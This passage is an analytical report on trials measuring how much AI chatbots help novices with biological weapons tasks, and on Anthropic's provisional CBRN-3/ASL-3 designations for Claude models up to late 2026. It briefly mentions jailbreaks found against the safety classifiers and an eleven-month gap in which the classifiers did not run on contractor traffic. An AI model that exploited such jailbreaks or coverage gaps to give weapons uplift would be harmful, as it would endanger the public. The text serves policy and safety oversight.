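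AI did not help on the long virology task, where people scored 0.534 with it and 0.582 without, a difference that could easily be chance. This was the task most like the long assignments that Anthropic gave Claude. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had little to add because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so participants could read about the right method instead of searching for it. They had not given the paper to the chatbots. They also left out a required part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help. These problems make the result weak evidence, although it fits the idea that chatbots help beginners largely by finding the right source.

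Anthropic released Opus 4 halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants, or about six people, used it. Zhang and colleagues found that using it had no significant effect on the results, but with so few users, they could have detected only a very large effect. Like the Active Site trial, the study is evidence about mid-2025 chatbots in general.

It supports what was already the strongest part of Anthropic's case, that a novice with a good model can produce much better biological work on paper. It does not resolve the doubt about the laboratory. It gives some support for stronger safeguards, because 89.6% of the people who used AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' existing safeguards. Few of them used Opus 4, so that figure is almost no evidence of how well its new classifiers worked.

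### Why the uplift figures do not compare

The three headline figures are 4.16× for computer work, 2.53× for Anthropic's written plans and 1.42× for the laboratory. They are different kinds of number, so ranking them would be misleading.

| Trial | Figure | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 4.16× | Odds of a correct answer |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 2.53× | Average marks for a plan |
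| Active Site, pooled estimate | 1.42× | Rates of success at a typical laboratory task |

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Going from a 20% to a 50% success rate multiplies the rate by 2.5, but it multiplies the odds by 4, from 0.25 to 1. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of success rates, and the gap widens as success becomes more common. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times "more accurate", but their accuracy was only about 3.5 times as high.

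The choice of measure can change how large an effect looks. In the Active Site trial, the success rate for cell culture was 1.25 times as high with AI, and the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high. Treating Anthropic's average scores of 63% and 25% as chances of success gives an odds ratio of about 5.1, which would rank its trial above the computer study instead of below it.

Even that conversion is artificial, because Anthropic's graders gave partial credit. If they had counted only plans that would work, both groups would have scored zero and there would have been no ratio to report. The laboratory researchers, however, counted only complete successes in their main outcome.

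The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go, as it did in Anthropic's trial. The ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 for cell culture, where 55.3% of people succeeded without AI, but it could have reached 20 in the computer study, where people without AI got about 5% right.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both February trials, takes the 4.16× figure as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. That is probably true, but the numbers behind the ratios are better evidence. Novices with AI outscored virologists on a virology test, while in the laboratory about 95% of participants with AI failed to complete the core tasks.

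The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. This matters for CBRN-3, which covers people with science degrees. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but they had excluded anyone with much laboratory experience.

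### Trials with newer models

In November 2026, Reflection AI reported a small trial of its own model, Beam. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, as their only source of help. The company wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models already available. Anthropic instead compares a model with the internet of 2023, so the trial cannot show whether newer models give more uplift than Opus 4 did. The results were not statistically significant and covered a single virus. Reflection AI is also in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

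Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial as models improve. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed did not expect a dramatic change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, they would put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.7%, up from 0.3%.

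Those forecasts may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the Active Site trial, and that they handle badly written prompts better. Both improvements should help beginners most, though nobody can be sure how much until beginners use the newer models in a laboratory.

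## Whether the provisional designation was ever confirmed

Anthropic has never published a finding on whether Claude Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It promised in May 2025 to keep evaluating the model, but in its clearest later statement, from February 2026, it said only that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk. By then it was applying the "provisional" protections to every new model about as capable as Opus 4.

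### August and September 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update to Opus 4, in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company again applied ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure", for the reasons it had given in May. Its policy did not require new tests because Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4. Anthropic still ran some tests, all automated, mainly to rule out ASL-4. It did not run an uplift trial or expert red teaming, or arrange new pre-release tests with the government institutes.

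These tests could show that the two models were similar, but not whether either had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 and 0.67 on the two long virology tasks, compared with 0.84 and 0.72 for Opus 4. In May, Anthropic had reported the first Opus 4 score as 0.83. Anthropic described the biology results as "substantially below concerning thresholds". It must have meant the ASL-4 thresholds, because 0.86 is above the 0.80 threshold it had set as evidence of ASL-3 ability.

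In September 2025, Anthropic still called the Opus 4 decision precautionary and wrote that only the Opus 4 family had ASL-3 protections. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 received them later that month.) Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk and about whether anyone could estimate it meaningfully. It expected a laboratory trial it was helping to fund to be important to its assessment, and that trial might plausibly have shown whether the designation was needed. The results came out in February 2026, but they were too uncertain to settle the question.

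### How later models inherited the question

*Risk Report* (2026), published that same month, contains Anthropic's only later statement about Opus 4 itself. According to the report, since launching Opus 4 the company has required ASL-3 for any model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it judges by automated tests. The company saves the more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 is still open.

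It makes sense not to pay for a trial on a model that will get the safeguards whatever the result. But this means that Anthropic doesn't run its most direct test on the models most likely to have crossed the threshold, so it is unlikely ever to find that one has.

When Anthropic presented evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, it reused the May 2025 results for Opus 4 from the uplift trial and the expert red teaming, although the automated scores had changed since then.

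| Test | Anthropic's line in May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Best ASL-3 model, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Four parts (Opus 4.6) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | 41.1% | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) |
| Uplift trial | 2.8× | 2.53× | No newer result |

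The score of 0.912 on task 2 is a large improvement over Opus 4. If the five attempts are independent, about 38% of single attempts succeed, up from about 22% for Opus 4.

By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored above the rule-in line on both virology tasks and above the line for every other automated evaluation in the table. Anthropic still concluded only that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold, and that it was highly uncertain, so passing the rule-in lines did not confirm that the models met it.

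Anthropic gives three reasons why strong scores are inconclusive. It doesn't know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and it has to test models on safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Experiments can narrow the disagreement about tacit knowledge. The other two problems are harder to resolve, because researchers can't recruit a representative sample of attackers and shouldn't run the real task as a test.

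The report also labels an uplift of 2.8× as the "ASL-3 threshold" and does not mention the 5× line. 2.8× was only the lower of the trial's two lines in May 2025, and Anthropic does not explain the change. If Anthropic now counts any uplift above 2.8× as crossing the threshold, a trial could in principle confirm that a model has crossed it, which was probably impossible with the 5× line.

### Why Anthropic stopped expecting a clear answer

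On 24 February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.0. In the announcement, it used biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those results don't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but they take so long that newer models are out before they finish.

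This is a fair description of what happened with Opus 4, but the point about slow trials is weaker than it looks. A late trial can still test whether an old model crossed the threshold. A positive result for Opus 4 would stay useful because its more capable successors would very probably have crossed the threshold too, though a negative result would reveal little about them.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, relays another of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive was probably weak for Opus 4 and CBRN-3, since the ASL-3 protections were ready and uncertainty about whether the model had reached the threshold was enough to require them. It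 would have been much stronger at CBRN-4, for which Anthropic had not written a standard.

### What became of CBRN-3

In version 3.0, Anthropic renamed the threshold "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" and now labels it CB-1. The core of the definition is the same, but Anthropic removed the alternative version, under which help with either obtaining or deploying a weapon was enough.

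Anthropic also narrowed the threshold. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, which it considers limited more by access to materials than by knowledge, and it now requires that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Neither change would have made much difference to Opus 4, because nearly all the public evidence was about biological weapons with that potential.

The change in baseline could matter more. The 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, but version 3.0 gives no such date. In its February report, Anthropic describes help well beyond what is "currently available on the public internet". If that is now the baseline, the threshold gets harder to reach whenever free AI tools improve, even if a novice with the model becomes no less dangerous.

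For models that reach the threshold, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund count this among the policy's few unilateral commitments and call it relatively modest because the protections already existed. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, even though it dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

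The commitment leaves room to change the details. By February, Anthropic had put less emphasis on checking conversations after the fact, one of the layers it had described in May 2025, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. It had also repeatedly changed the classifiers, partly to make them more robust and partly to make them cheaper. It said no universal jailbreak had become publicly known since the launch, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones researchers found privately.

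Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise, which is why it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 in 2025. Version 3.0 drops that requirement. Anthropic must instead discuss in regular Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and it may answer that it does not know. It has continued to treat models as though they had crossed a threshold when it is unsure, though the policy no longer requires this.

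### Where newer models stand

By October 2026, Anthropic had still not established whether Opus 4 had the capability it said it "cannot rule out". In its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having the capability because the model is more capable than earlier ones that it "conservatively treated" the same way. Its reasoning for Claude Opus 5.5 is almost identical. Each decision relies on an earlier one, going back to Opus 4.

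The small models are now included too. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 in October 2025, but a year later it treated Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, based on automated tests alone. Haiku 5.5 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 or better on four of those tests.

Readers can easily mistake this treatment for a finding. The AI news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic concluded Claude Mythos 5 "met" CB-1. Anthropic was more cautious in its October statement, where it said it can't be fully confident about any model.

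Anthropic did become more pessimistic about the risk itself. In February 2026, it rated the catastrophic risk from its models in this category as "very low but not negligible". By the autumn it had dropped the "very", and it also revised the February rating to "low", as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The rating also depends on how well the safeguards work, and Anthropic had found a gap in them, so the change is not evidence that the models had crossed the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's August disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

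The gap began in the month Anthropic launched Opus 4 and lasted eleven months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and outside vendors had vetted them, but 50,000 is still a lot of people to leave outside the main protection. During that time, the ASL-3 safeguards covered less than an outsider would have assumed.

### A precaution with no end date

Anthropic's main argument for proceeding without establishing that a model has crossed the threshold is that the possible harm is so great that even a modest increase in the chance of an attack deserves high priority. On that view, the safeguards are justified either way, and proving that a model has crossed the threshold would take a lot of resources without changing what the company does. Williams and Freund make a related argument about the new policy as a whole: being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments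 a company won't follow. They also warn that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Mowshowitz is less comfortable with thresholds that work this way. He still takes them seriously, but no longer expects leading AI companies to apply them literally. He expects a company to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it is technically below, and to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far. But the original idea was to agree in advance on what would trigger which response, and he wants companies to honour that even when it seems unnecessary, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to.

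Gentic.news argues that thresholds of this kind are biased towards "not crossed", because a company needs strong evidence to declare a crossing and the tests rarely provide it. It cites Opus 4 as an example and proposes intermediate warning levels. The bias is real, but Opus 4 still had safeguards because the 2025 policy required them even without a declared crossing. More levels would help only if the tests could distinguish between them. Anthropic's uplift trial already had an inconclusive zone between its two lines, and the company still could not say whether Opus 4 was above or below the lower one.

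Anthropic was right to keep the protections, but the critics are right that the threshold now has little effect on which models get them. In practice, whether a new Claude model gets ASL-3 depends on whether it is about as capable as Opus 4. That standard is simple and errs on the side of safety, but it doesn't measure how far the danger has grown. A model slightly better than Opus 4 and one several times more useful to an attacker both count as CB-1, though the second may need much stronger safeguards.

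Anthropic is now taking a similar precaution at the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold, but it restricts access to some biology research that could be used for good or harm in Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the model. MCNAIR warns that the evaluations behind that conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. An unnecessary precaution would do more harm here than for Opus 4, because the first classifiers blocked a narrow range of requests that few legitimate users would make, while the broader restrictions affect research that could lead to new medicines. In February, Anthropic doubted whether safeguards covering every use relevant to novel weapons would do society more good than harm.
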